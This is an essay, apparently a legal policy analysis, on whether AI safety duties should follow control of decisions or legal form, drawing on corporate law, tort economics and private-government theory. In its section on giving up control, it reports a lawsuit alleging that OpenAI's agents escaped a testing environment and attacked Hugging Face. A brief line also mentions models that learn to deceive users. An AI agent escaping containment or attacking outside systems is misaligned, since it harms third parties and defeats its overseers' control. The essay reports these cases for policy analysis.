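# Should AI Safety Duties Follow Control of Decisions or Legal Form?

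## The question and the developers it concerns

AI safety laws require the people who build AI models to assess, reduce or disclose a model's risks, or to report accidents. Each such obligation is a safety duty and needs a duty-bearer, a person or body that must perform it and that answers for failing to. When the developer is an ordinary company, choosing the duty-bearer looks easy because the company itself can owe the duty. The choice is harder when a charity controls the company, when strangers pool their computers over the internet, or when the developers never registered as a legal entity.

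Three different developers could train the same AI model, one that finds and exploits flaws in the software that runs water plants well enough for an untrained person to shut one down. The first developer is a publicly traded company. The second is a company whose board is appointed by a charity. The third is a group of forty volunteers who know one another by screen names on a chat server and train the model on computers that some of them own and others rent. The model is equally dangerous in all three cases. In each case, someone should test it before release, someone should tell the authorities if it causes an accident, and someone should pay a fine if neither is done.

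An official can write to the listed company and expect it to do all three. The official can also write to the second company, but if the charity's trustees told its directors to skip the tests, the company pays the fine and the trustees pay nothing. The volunteers have no address, so the official might pick the person who started the training run, whoever pays for the chat server, or all forty, including the one who only corrected spelling in the documentation.

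### What incorporation does

Incorporation creates a legal person, which can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. In *Rise of the Firm*, Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire likewise describe modern business firms as entities that own assets and incur liabilities separately from their owners and managers. Hansmann and Kraakman had earlier defined a legal entity more simply, in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000), as having designated managers who can commit it to contracts and a designated pool of assets from which its creditors can collect.

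If a shareholder goes bankrupt, the shareholder's personal creditors can take over the shares, but they cannot break up the company to get their money. Limited liability protects the shareholders' houses and savings from the company's creditors. Hansmann and Kraakman rank the protection of the company's own assets well above limited liability, though most people would probably name limited liability as the point of having a company. They think people could not practicably arrange the protection of the company's assets by contract alone.

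Both protections matter to a regulator. The protection of company assets keeps money in one place, where a court can reach it. Limited liability caps what the court can collect because, with rare exceptions, shareholders owe nothing more once the company's assets run out. Company law also helps the regulator by providing a name on a public register, an office or agent that accepts legal papers and, in many countries, a list of the directors.

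An unincorporated group is a group of people who act together for a purpose without forming a company or other registered body, and by default it has none of this. The Scottish Law Commission's *Report on Unincorporated Associations* (2009) describes the consequences for Scottish clubs and voluntary bodies. The association cannot make a contract, so an office-bearer or member has to take on the obligation personally. It cannot own property, so individuals hold the property as trustees, and somebody must transfer it again when a trustee dies or leaves. A representative who does harm while acting for the association is personally liable, and the Commission found it unclear whether the office-bearers or the whole membership are liable as well.

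American law has had similar problems. In New York, a plaintiff cannot sue an unincorporated association under its name alone but can sue its president or treasurer, according to a condominium case reported in New York Appellate Digest's *Naming the President of an Unincorporated Association as a Defendant* (2015). A chat server usually has neither officer. The California Law Revision Commission, which proposes reforms to that state's law, describes a harsher result of the traditional approach, under which a member could be jointly and severally liable for a wrong by the association whether or not the member exercised any control over it. Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole sum from any one of the people liable, so the volunteer who only corrected the spelling could have to pay for all the harm at the water plant. States, including California, have dealt with such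 problems piecemeal.

A legislature can still put a duty on an unincorporated group. As the Scottish Law Commission points out, statutes routinely do this by assuming that the group exists as a legal entity, although strictly speaking it does not. Associations can commit a wide variety of criminal offences, and they pay taxes much as companies do. The difficulty is in enforcing the duty, when an official needs someone to write to and assets to collect from.

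The Commission proposed giving legal personality, without registration, to non-profit associations of at least two members with a suitable written constitution. The constitution would have to state, among other things, the association's name and purpose, how it chooses its managers and what happens to its assets if it dissolves. A bowls club could meet these requirements, but forty people with a pinned message of house rules probably couldn't, so even a generous reform of this kind might leave them without legal personality.

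### How ownership and control come apart

Identifying the legal person that trained a model does not establish who decided how to train it. Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors would never watch over other people's money as anxiously as partners watch over their own. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) begins its history of the subject with that complaint. It credits Adolf Berle, a law professor, and Gardiner Means, an economist, with the first systematic evidence of how far ownership and control had separated in large American companies, but gives some of the credit to an earlier book by the Harvard economist William Ripley.

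In "The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control", a chapter of *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, Berle and Means (1932) distinguish three roles: having an interest in an enterprise, having power over it and acting on its behalf. A craftsman who owned his workshop filled all three. Nineteenth-century owners kept the interest and the power but hired managers to act for the enterprise. In the large corporation, shareholders have kept only the interest, and the power has passed to another group, which Berle and Means call "the control".

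To find that group, Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, proposed a working test based on who has the actual power to select the board of directors, or a majority of it. That power may come from share ownership, a legal device or pressure. He allowed for exceptions, such as a bank that dictates policy to a company deeply in debt to it.

Investors could use legal devices to control large companies with a small investment. The Van Sweringen brothers stacked holding companies, each with a controlling block of shares in the next, and with less than twenty million dollars they controlled eight major railroads whose assets exceeded two billion. Managers could control a company without investing in it at all. Where ownership is widely scattered, a single shareholder's vote has almost no effect, so shareholders either don't vote or sign their votes over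 to a committee that the existing managers have appointed, which lets the managers choose their own successors.

Means sorted the 200 largest American companies at the end of 1929 by who ultimately controlled them.

| Basis of ultimate control | Share of companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 44% | 58% |
| Legal device | 21% | 22% |
| Minority shareholding | 23% | 14% |
| Majority shareholding | 5% | 2% |
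| Near-complete private ownership | 6% | 4% |
| In the hands of a receiver | 1% | negligible |

These figures are less certain than they look. Means had reasonably definite information for nearly two-thirds of the companies and relied on newspaper reports and what he called "street knowledge" for the rest. He wrote that in many cases the company's own management would have been puzzled to say who was in control. That difficulty matters for any legal duty that depends on who controls a company.

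The separation matters because the people in control may want something different from what the owners want. In an example from Berle and Means, someone who owns 60 per cent of a company sells it a property and makes a million dollars at the company's expense. He loses $600,000 of that as a shareholder but is still $400,000 ahead, and the other shareholders bear the rest of the loss. He would gain even more if his stake were smaller. But managers with professional pride may also keep labour standards higher than profit requires. Similarly, the people in control of an AI developer might rush out a model that its owners would rather delay, or hold back one that the owners would like to sell.

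The methods of controlling a company have not changed much. *How Are U.S. Family Firms Controlled?* (Villalonga and Amit, 2009) examines shares with extra votes, pyramids of companies, agreements that transfer votes between shareholders, and board seats out of proportion to votes. When the AI developer Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, a special class of stock gave seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes, while a separate trust could elect or remove most of the board, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026).

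Courts have not settled on one meaning of control either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What History Tells Us About Non-Majority Control* (2026) finds two schools in the decisions of Delaware, whose law governs many American companies. One school looked at who controlled the board, discounted every source of influence except shares and treated a 35 per cent holding as the practical minimum for control. The other looked at who controlled the company's conduct and would consider a smaller holding together with several other sources of influence.

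For safety duties, the question is who controls safety decisions, which is narrower than who runs the company. A safety decision is a choice that changes the risk a model poses, such as starting training, releasing the model, removing a safeguard or withdrawing the model from use. Control over that decision is the power to make, veto or reverse it, whether that power comes from law, contract or practice. An engineer with the only password to a server can have such control without any say over who sits on the board.

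### What developers make, and who they are

To train a model, developers run data through it and adjust its internal numbers, the weights or parameters, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models a common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with a trillion parameters and twenty trillion tokens would need about

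6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day, so the term refers to different models each year. These models have generally needed enormous amounts of compute to train, and several laws use training compute as a threshold. This measure is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is not yet a model to test.

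A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests to the model can later add safeguards or switch it off. If the developer publishes the weights instead, making the model open-weight, anyone can download, run and modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, as The DropTimes' *Editor's Pick* summarises it, also requires the developer to share the complete code for training and running the system and sufficiently detailed information about the training data.

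Companies make most of the large models. Industry produced all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI index tracked in 2022, according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law. Some of these companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, are ordinary corporations. Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. This legal form does not specify who chooses the directors, which might be outside investors, the founders or another organisation.

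A nonprofit corporation is also a legal person, but it has no shareholders and may not distribute its profits to the people who run it. It can develop models itself or control a for-profit company that does. The blog post *Who Is Looking Out for You When AI Goes Wrong?* describes OpenAI as having the second arrangement.

Unincorporated groups have trained models too. EleutherAI began as a handful of volunteers on a chat server, and BigScience brought together researchers from many institutions for a single project. If the members of such a group mean to make a profit together, the law in many countries treats them as a partnership, even without a written agreement.

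In decentralised training, many parties contribute computers and no central body coordinates the run. The person who wrote the software may not know whose machines it runs on. Open-source projects are harder to classify, because a company, a foundation or a few friends may maintain the main copy of the code while people with no formal tie to them write much of it. Once a model is released, strangers can also make modified versions that the original developers have never seen.

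### Three grounds for placing a duty

A legislator could assign duties by control, placing each one on whoever can make, veto or reverse the relevant safety decision. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web project Drupal, divides responsibility this way in *Responsibility follows control*, on his site dri.es. A model's developer controls training, testing and release. A repository, the website from which others download the model, controls security checks and access restrictions. A company that builds a product on the model controls which data and tools the product can reach and which of its actions need a person's approval. Several of them may bear responsibility for one accident, because each had a different chance to prevent it. Buytaert grants that control is not all that matters. Under this approach, the charity's trustees could owe a duty for the tests they told the directors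 to skip, and among the volunteers the duty would fall on those who could have stopped the release.

If duties follow legal form, the status that the law gives an organisation, they fall instead on the registered body that trained the model, whoever controls it. Both companies in the puzzle would owe the same duty, and appointing the board would not by itself give the charity one. The legislator would have to treat the volunteer group as if it were a legal person, hold its members individually responsible, require them to register, or exempt them.

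The remaining ground is governing power. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses the term private government for authority over people who have no say in how it is used, and on this view those who hold such authority should owe the public some of what governments owe it. Berle and Means wrote in 1932 that the problems of corporate control had become problems of "economic government". *Silicon Sovereigns* compares today's technology companies to the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of global trade and had its own army. The essay concedes that the modern companies may lack economic and military power on that scale, but describes their cultural and political influence as arguably greater. A legislator who accepted this ground would ask how many people are subject to a developer's decisions and what say they have in them. The legislator might then require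 much more of the listed company than of the forty volunteers, although the model is the same.

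## The case for following control and the case for following legal form

### Why duties might follow control

The case for control rests on four premises.

1. A safety duty exists to make harm from a model less likely or less severe.
2. Only someone who can change what happens to the model can do that.
3. Whoever makes a decision about a model usually knows more about its risks than outsiders do.
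4. Developers choose their own legal form, so they can escape a duty that depends on form by choosing another one.

If these are true, each duty belongs with whoever controls the relevant safety decision.

Accident law has a similar argument. Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of law, proposed that liability for an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", roughly the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that he wanted to minimise the total of three costs: accidents and the precautions against them, spreading losses, and administering the system.

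In an ordinary negligence case, a court decides whether the defendant should have prevented the accident. Under a formula from a 1947 American case, the defendant should have done so if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposed that courts skip this calculation and determine only which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. That party would then do the calculation itself, since it would have to pay for either the precaution or the accident.

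To take invented figures, suppose the model that can shut down water plants has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of damage, an expected loss of $10 million. The developer could remove the dangerous skill before release for $2 million, or 5,000 water plants could each spend $20,000 on better defences, a total of $100 million. If the plants bear the losses, each faces an expected loss of only $2,000 and won't spend $20,000 to prevent it. If the developer bears the losses, it will spend $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million.

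A court in Venice reasoned this way in 2003, after a pupil fell against the glass wall of a school gym. It held the education authorities liable and added that this was also efficient, because they were best placed to control the risk and invest in precautions. The girl could have protected herself only by giving up the class.

Calabresi was concerned with who pays after an accident, whereas a safety duty requires someone to act beforehand. This makes control more important, because anyone with enough money or insurance can pay damages, but only someone with access to the model and authority over it can test it or withhold its weights.

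Control isn't enough, though, because Hirschoff and Calabresi's test also requires the knowledge to weigh the costs. A cloud company that rents computers to the forty volunteers could stop their training run by cutting them off, but it may not know what they are training. It could obey an order to stop the run but would be a poor choice for assessing the model's risks.

The premise about information is also too broad. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a chain in which a developer trains a model, one or more deployers adapt it for particular purposes, and users generate output with it. No single actor fully understands how the system works, so controllers know, at best, about their own decisions. This favours assigning duties decision by decision, as Buytaert does when he says that responsibility follows control, rather than looking for one person who controls everything.

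The word "cheapest" can mislead because it suggests only one party should be liable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on the economist Steven Shavell, warns that when several parties can each reduce a harm, exempting one of them from liability encourages that party to invest too little in prevention. In its example, current law exposes the human supervisor who approved an AI agent's last step to liability, but not the designer of the memory system that caused the error.

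### Negligence and the people who decide

Bryan Choi, a law professor, argues in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that the law should focus on the people who build and maintain AI systems, rather than on the technology or the company. He says most approaches to AI safety concentrate on technical attributes, such as training compute, or on whether a product is defective, which lets engineers dissociate themselves from the harm they do. In a negligence case, a court would examine whether the people who designed, tested and maintained a system had been careful enough.

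Legal form makes little difference to this standard. Courts judge a teenager with a new driving licence and a professional racing driver by the same test, and Choi would expect an unpaid hobbyist who builds models to know what any reasonably prudent modeller knows. The standard does vary with the kind of work. A court might expect a modeller to know as much as someone with a doctorate in machine learning, but expect someone who cleans training data to know only as much as a school or college graduate. The forty volunteers could not excuse themselves by saying that they never incorporated, but much less would be expected of the one who corrected the spelling than of the one who designed the tests.

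Choi doubts that AI developers agree enough about good practice for courts to apply a single standard of reasonable care. He suggests that the rule for doctors and lawyers, who are liable only if they depart from an established custom of their profession, may fit better. That rule would protect an AI developer who followed a respectable minority school of thought, but not one who did something that no school accepts.

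Negligence cannot replace safety duties because it requires an injury. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone may get a ticket but is not negligent. Similarly, a developer who skips the tests but harms nobody owes no damages, so a statute has to penalize the conduct. An injured person must also show that the carelessness caused the injury, which is difficult if the developer can argue that more safety work would not have prevented it.

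Choi's account also supports the premise that people escape duties by choosing a legal form. Employers share liability for their employees' negligence, so an AI company might try to avoid liability by classifying the workers who clean its data as independent contractors, outsourcing development, or reusing open-source code. Choi calls this "liability arbitrage".

### Giving up control to escape the duty

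A rule based on control also has a serious flaw, because people can escape the duty by giving up control or hiding it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that operators of AI programs could avoid liability by failing to control them. Ordinary accident law has a related problem. Guttel (2007), in *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions*, argues that when courts compare what each side could have done to prevent an accident, they give people a reason to choose precautions that shift liability to someone else.

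An AI developer could publish a model's weights and then truthfully say that it cannot recall them. The volunteers could arrange their training run so that no one person can stop it. The charity's trustees could give the company's directors their instructions in conversation and write nothing down.

A legislator can answer much of this objection by imposing the duty at the last moment the developer has control. The developer fully controls the model until it publishes the weights, and publishing them is itself a safety decision. If the law requires tests before release, the duty to run them arises while the developer still controls the model, and publishing the weights does not end it.

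The same reasoning applies when a developer loses control by accident. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state's lawyers it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If responsibility ended when control did, OpenAI would not be responsible for what the agents did after they escaped. But the state relies on an earlier decision, alleging that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, as reported in L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims. Choi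 would probably sympathize with the state's approach, since he thinks a developer that sends out a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible even if it could not foresee exactly what the system would do.

Tying the duty to a point in time works best for duties that a developer can complete before it gives up control, such as testing. It works less well for continuing duties, because a developer that has published the weights can't add safeguards to other people's copies and may never hear about an accident. A legislator could still require the developer to prepare while it has control, for example by testing how the model behaves with its safeguards removed.

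Decentralised training is a harder case. If nobody can stop a run once it has started, the last moment of control may be when someone launches it or publishes the software, long before there is a model to test. No choice of moment helps with the trustees' lunch, because a regulator would first have to find out about the lunch.

### Why duties might follow legal form

Supporters of legal form can accept that only people with control can prevent harm and still reject a rule based on control, because they would start from what makes a law workable. People must be able to know in advance that a duty binds them. A regulator must have someone to write to, something to inspect and assets from which to collect a fine. Courts must be able to settle who owes the duty without spending more on that question than on the safety failure itself. Supporters would argue that a registered body meets these requirements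 better than a set of people who may or may not have had control, so it should owe the duty and can then discipline its own staff.

The argument about notice is strong in large organisations. A company's legal form is clear, but whether someone controls it can be much less certain, as Means's survey and the disagreement among Delaware's judges show. An investor with an unused right to veto a model's release might not learn that it had owed a duty until a court ruled that it had. There is less uncertainty when the law concerns a particular decision. The person who publishes a model's weights, for example, knows that they are doing so. A statute that listed the safety decisions it covered would give most people fair warning, although holders of unused vetoes and informal influence might still be surprised.

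California's suit shows how much registration helps an official who wants to act. The state was able to name OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants without first proving who at either body had approved the tests. It also listed 100 "Does", a legal term for defendants it has not yet named but may add later. If the forty volunteers had run the same tests, the state might have had only Does to sue.

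The argument about cost uses Calabresi's own reasoning against control. He included administrative costs among those to minimise, and he expected his test to save money because courts would no longer have to decide whether someone should have prevented an accident. But they would still have to decide who was best placed to prevent it. In a dispute over control, that could mean reading years of messages between a company, its investors and its parent charity, whereas an official can check a company's legal status on a register in minutes.

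By Calabresi's accounting, legal form is the better basis for duties whenever it saves more in administrative costs than it adds in harm by placing some duties on the wrong party. The saving plausibly exceeds the harm for an annual filing, which almost anyone in the organisation could prepare. That is much less plausible for the decision to release a model that could shut down water plants, where the harm from one misplaced duty might exceed the cost of many years of litigation.

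The main weakness of a rule based on legal form is that it doesn't cover people who act without a legal entity. Where there is a registered body, the rule covers only that body, so it would miss the charity's trustees.

A legislator could respond by making a legal form compulsory. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring every AI company in the United States to obtain a public charter. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, a new authority would approve the rest, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. This would give regulators a list of the developers that applied. But the proposal, which is not yet a bill, does not define "AI company". If the volunteers trained a model without a charter, a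 prosecutor would still have to decide which of them to charge, most obviously by finding out who had started the run and who could have stopped it.

Registration can also help to establish control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who holds each layer of an AI system, from the computers it runs on to the records of its conduct. If a layer failed, the participant that controlled it would be liable. Officials could look up the responsible party in the register, and the duty would still follow control as long as the entries were accurate.

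### Regulating large developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the best-known American proposal to build AI safety law around organisations. They argue that the law should apply to large AI developers as such, rather than depend mainly on the properties of particular models or on how people use them. Their sample text covers any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they suggest that legislators could count spending on compute instead.

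Their main objection to rules based on models is that training compute is a poor guide to danger. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more compute while it works on a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

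Training compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or the work repeated when a run fails and restarts. Developers could exploit the answers to stay just under a threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) likewise warns that if the rules exclude repeated work and abandoned versions, developers could leave substantial parts of the process uncounted. A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous ability, but a developer could then avoid the law by not looking for such abilities.

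Rules based on use have different problems. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, might have required a small business to write an impact assessment if it advertised a job on social media, because the site's algorithm would influence who saw the advertisement. Users also cannot easily detect a flaw that arose in training, such as a tendency to deceive them.

Some dangers do not come from any one model. A spy might steal an important algorithm, or an employee might sabotage an AI company's security systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail. They contrast both with drug companies, whose pills don't usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory. When the danger depends on everything an organisation does, they think the law should cover the organisation. The law could then require regular reports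 on dangerous new abilities without defining when an updated model counts as a new one.

These are good reasons for choosing developers over models as the trigger, the condition that makes the law apply, but they have little bearing on who inside or behind a developer should owe the duties. A law with a compute threshold could put its duties on a company, and one with a spending threshold could put some of its duties on whoever controls the company's safety decisions.

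Recent American proposals combine the two kinds of trigger. Anthropic's framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would place its main duties on organisations that train models above 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A laboratory that spent $1.2 billion on such a model and sold nothing would meet Anthropic's test but not the draft bill's.

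Start-up investors prefer revenue tests for that reason. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* that small teams sometimes build costly models, so cost thresholds may not separate small developers from large ones. The firm has a stake in the answer, but it identifies a real choice between exempting developers that cannot afford compliance and covering those that can build something dangerous.

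Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their proposal might cover too few developers. If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a rule for the biggest spenders will not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the rest. They maintain that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need rules of their own. The forty volunteers would never spend anywhere near a billion dollars, so the proposal would not cover their water-plant model.

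### Dividing a developer to stay under the threshold

A developer could also try to avoid a spending threshold by reorganising. Suppose a company spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research and divides the work among three subsidiaries that spend $400 million each. All three would fall below the $1 billion threshold unless the law added their spending together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with such manoeuvres before, for example through veil piercing in company law and common-control tests in banking. They also expect evasion to be obvious, because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier. That seems right for a well-known company that suddenly splits in three, but it is less reassuring for a new group of companies that nobody was watching.

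Their sample text gives no method for adding up the spending of related bodies, but elsewhere in the paper they write of "related entities acting in concert". The wording matters because a law could count only affiliates together, meaning bodies of which one controls the other or which share a controller, or it could also count independent bodies that pursue a common project.

| Arrangement | Each counted separately | Affiliates counted together | All who act in concert counted together |
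|---|---|---|---|
| One company spends $1.2 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Three subsidiaries of one parent spend $400 million each on a shared programme | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Three independently owned companies spend $400 million each on a joint model | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Forty volunteers spend $50,000 each on a joint model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

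Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is partly about control, although it can look like a rule about legal form. It covers individuals as well as companies. To apply it to a developer split into subsidiaries, an official must find out who controls them or whether they are working together, unless a single body exceeds the threshold by itself.

### Duties that fit a company's role

*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a position paper from the software trade association BSA, makes a version of the argument from control. It proposes that "responsibilities should fit the role of the company". It distinguishes developers, who build models or systems, from integrators, who put a model into an application, and deployers, who use the result. Developers know how they trained a model but generally not how customers use it. Integrators know what they changed. Deployers can see the outputs,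 receive complaints and have a person supervise the system, but usually know little about its training.

BSA argues that duties matched to these roles would be workable and protect customers better, since each company would handle the risks it was best placed to find and fix. It points to privacy law, which separates controllers, who decide how and why to process personal data, from processors, who handle the data on the controllers' instructions.

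Legislators are receptive to this approach. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would place the lightest requirements on companies that only use other developers' AI tools. Colorado has gone further in a narrower field. Its 2026 law apportions fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026).

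The way rules define each role matters a great deal, and every company would prefer a definition that leaves it without duties. Fast Company Middle East describes a modelling exercise in which a weak rule for downstream applications allowed large AI providers to reduce their own safety effort. In some settings, rules that required both the provider and the downstream firm to contribute to safety gave consumers safer products and left both firms better off. A developer's duties therefore shouldn't shrink merely because its customers have duties too.

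BSA's roles also describe only what companies do to or with a model. The trustees who tell a company's directors to skip the tests are not developers, integrators or deployers, even though they made the decision about testing.

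## Whether private rule is a kind of government

Control and legal form are both ways to identify who can be held responsible for a dangerous model. The argument from governing power starts with the people a developer has power over. Its supporters say that if this power is a kind of government, the developer owes those people some of what a government owes its citizens. The idea is about a century old and was first applied to landlords and factory owners.

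### Property as power over other people

Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, attacked the belief that a government leaves people free if it does little more than protect property. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), he pointed out that to protect property, the government must prevent violence and also forbid people to touch a thing, however peacefully, without its owner's consent. The owner can therefore demand something in return for consent, such as five cents for a bag of peanuts. A worker with no savings must obey some employer or starve, and might have to accept disagreeable labour at a low wage, because the law also forbids him to eat food, farm land or run machines that belong to other people.

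Hale thought that workers and customers limited what he called the owners' "governing power", because workers could refuse to work and customers could refuse to pay. He also warned that calling an act coercive does not condemn it, since on his account nearly all incomes come from coercion of some kind. People on the left and the right now quote him against capitalism anyway. *Are Markets Coercive?*, by bleedingheartlibertarian, disputes that reading.

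The philosopher Morris Cohen compared owners with the state more directly in *Property and Sovereignty* (1927). Roman lawyers distinguished *dominium*, a person's rule over things, from *imperium*, a ruler's command over people. Cohen argued that anyone who owns what others need also has some *imperium*. A legislature that creates and enforces property rights therefore gives owners part of its own power. He concluded that the public may ask the same questions about an owner's power as about any other government, including whether it needs limits. He didn't conclude that property was wrong, because people always need some form of government.

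An AI developer's power over access fits this account well. The law prohibits outsiders from copying the weights from the developer's servers, so the developer can decide who uses the model, at what price and under what rules. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of that power.

### From property to government

In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that if democracy is justified in governing a state, it must also be justified in governing a business. Managers, like public officials, make decisions that other people have to obey. Dahl thought that if those people are competent to judge the decisions, they are entitled to a share in making them. He acknowledged that workers can quit, but argued that quitting can be so hard on them that the freedom to do it is no substitute for a vote.

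According to Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017), government exists wherever, in some part of life, some people "have the authority to issue orders to others, backed by sanctions" (quoted in Overland). It is private if those in authority treat their orders and their reasons for punishing people as "none of your business" (quoted in Raekstad). By this definition, most employers are private governments. Anderson proposed four protections for the people they govern: the freedom to leave, the rule of law, a set of rights that no employer may override, and a voice in how the workplace operates.

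In *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025), the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras applies a similar view to AI companies. She compares a company governed only by its shareholders to a Britain with a House of Lords and no House of Commons. She would give the company two chambers of representatives, one for investors and one for workers. The two chambers would choose the top managers together, and the workers' chamber could veto major strategic decisions. She thinks AI companies need this more than most companies do because outside regulators learn about the technology later than the people who build it, and know much less about it.

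Frank Pasquale, a law professor, extended the argument from workers to customers and traders. In *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty* (2017), an essay about Amazon, he argued that large digital companies were taking over some functions of government wherever their customers lived. Amazon sets the terms on which other businesses sell through its site and settles their disputes with buyers, as a small-claims court might.

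In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) makes the boldest version of this claim about AI developers. The same company trains the model, owns the infrastructure and changes the rules for users whenever it likes, so she regards its design choices as a constitution that nobody voted for. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its most capable model to about 50 vetted partners and withheld it from everyone else. Stanger accepts that this may have been the responsible course, but she objects that a private company made the decision alone, without public deliberation or anyone to answer to.

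### The freedom to leave

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied in 1972 that employers have any special power of command. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, they compared an employer who tells an employee to type a letter with a shopper who tells a grocer to sell her tuna. They argued that a dissatisfied employer, like a dissatisfied shopper, can only take his business elsewhere or sue, since dismissing an employee just means no longer buying that person's work.

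Anderson replied that by this reasoning Mussolini was not a dictator, because Italians could emigrate. The freedom to leave a relationship doesn't show that nobody gives orders within it. Employing someone also differs from shopping, because the shopper buys a particular tin, whereas the employer buys hours of someone's time and decides later how to fill them.

The economist Tyler Cowen made a more practical objection in a commentary printed in Anderson's book. He argued that employers compete for workers, so a company that bullies its staff will have to pay them more or lose them. He also argued that some rules that look oppressive protect workers, for example when a company dismisses someone for abusing colleagues online. Anderson relied on evidence about workers whom competition protects least, such as poultry plant workers whose supervisors won't let them leave the line to use a toilet.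 She also held that workers who are treated well only because their employer is generous are not free, since the employer can change its mind.

Anderson seems right that an employer can have authority over people who are free to quit. But Cowen's objection still matters to how much harm that authority does, because the harm depends on how easily people can leave. A poultry worker with no other job offers is more exposed to it than an AI engineer with three.

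### The line that American courts have drawn

The US Constitution restrains governments and mostly leaves private parties alone, so American courts have had to decide when a private body counts as a government, using a doctrine called state action. Its best-known case, *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), began when Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious literature on a sidewalk in Chickasaw, a town owned by a shipbuilding company. She refused to leave, and Alabama convicted her of trespass. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that the company's ownership did not entitle it to suppress free speech in a town that looked and worked like any other in America.

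The Court has since kept that principle narrow. It extended *Marsh* to a shopping centre in 1968 but had abandoned the extension by 1976. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), it held that the Constitution did not require an electricity company to give a customer notice and a hearing before cutting off her power, even though the state regulated the company heavily and the company may have had a monopoly.

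*Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) concerned a private nonprofit that New York City had chosen to run public-access television channels. The nonprofit suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment did not bind the nonprofit. Performing a public function makes a private body count as the state only if governments have traditionally performed that function and nobody else has. Very few functions qualify, among them running elections and running a company town.

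An AI developer that answers questions or closes accounts falls far short of this standard. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim about YouTube, which serves an enormous public but remains a private company. Under these rulings, an American court is very unlikely to impose duties on a developer merely because it resembles a government, though a legislature could still impose them by statute. Under *Halleck*, state action can also occur when a government compels a private body to do something or acts jointly with it, and recent events have made both situations more relevant to AI.

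### Employees, users and bystanders

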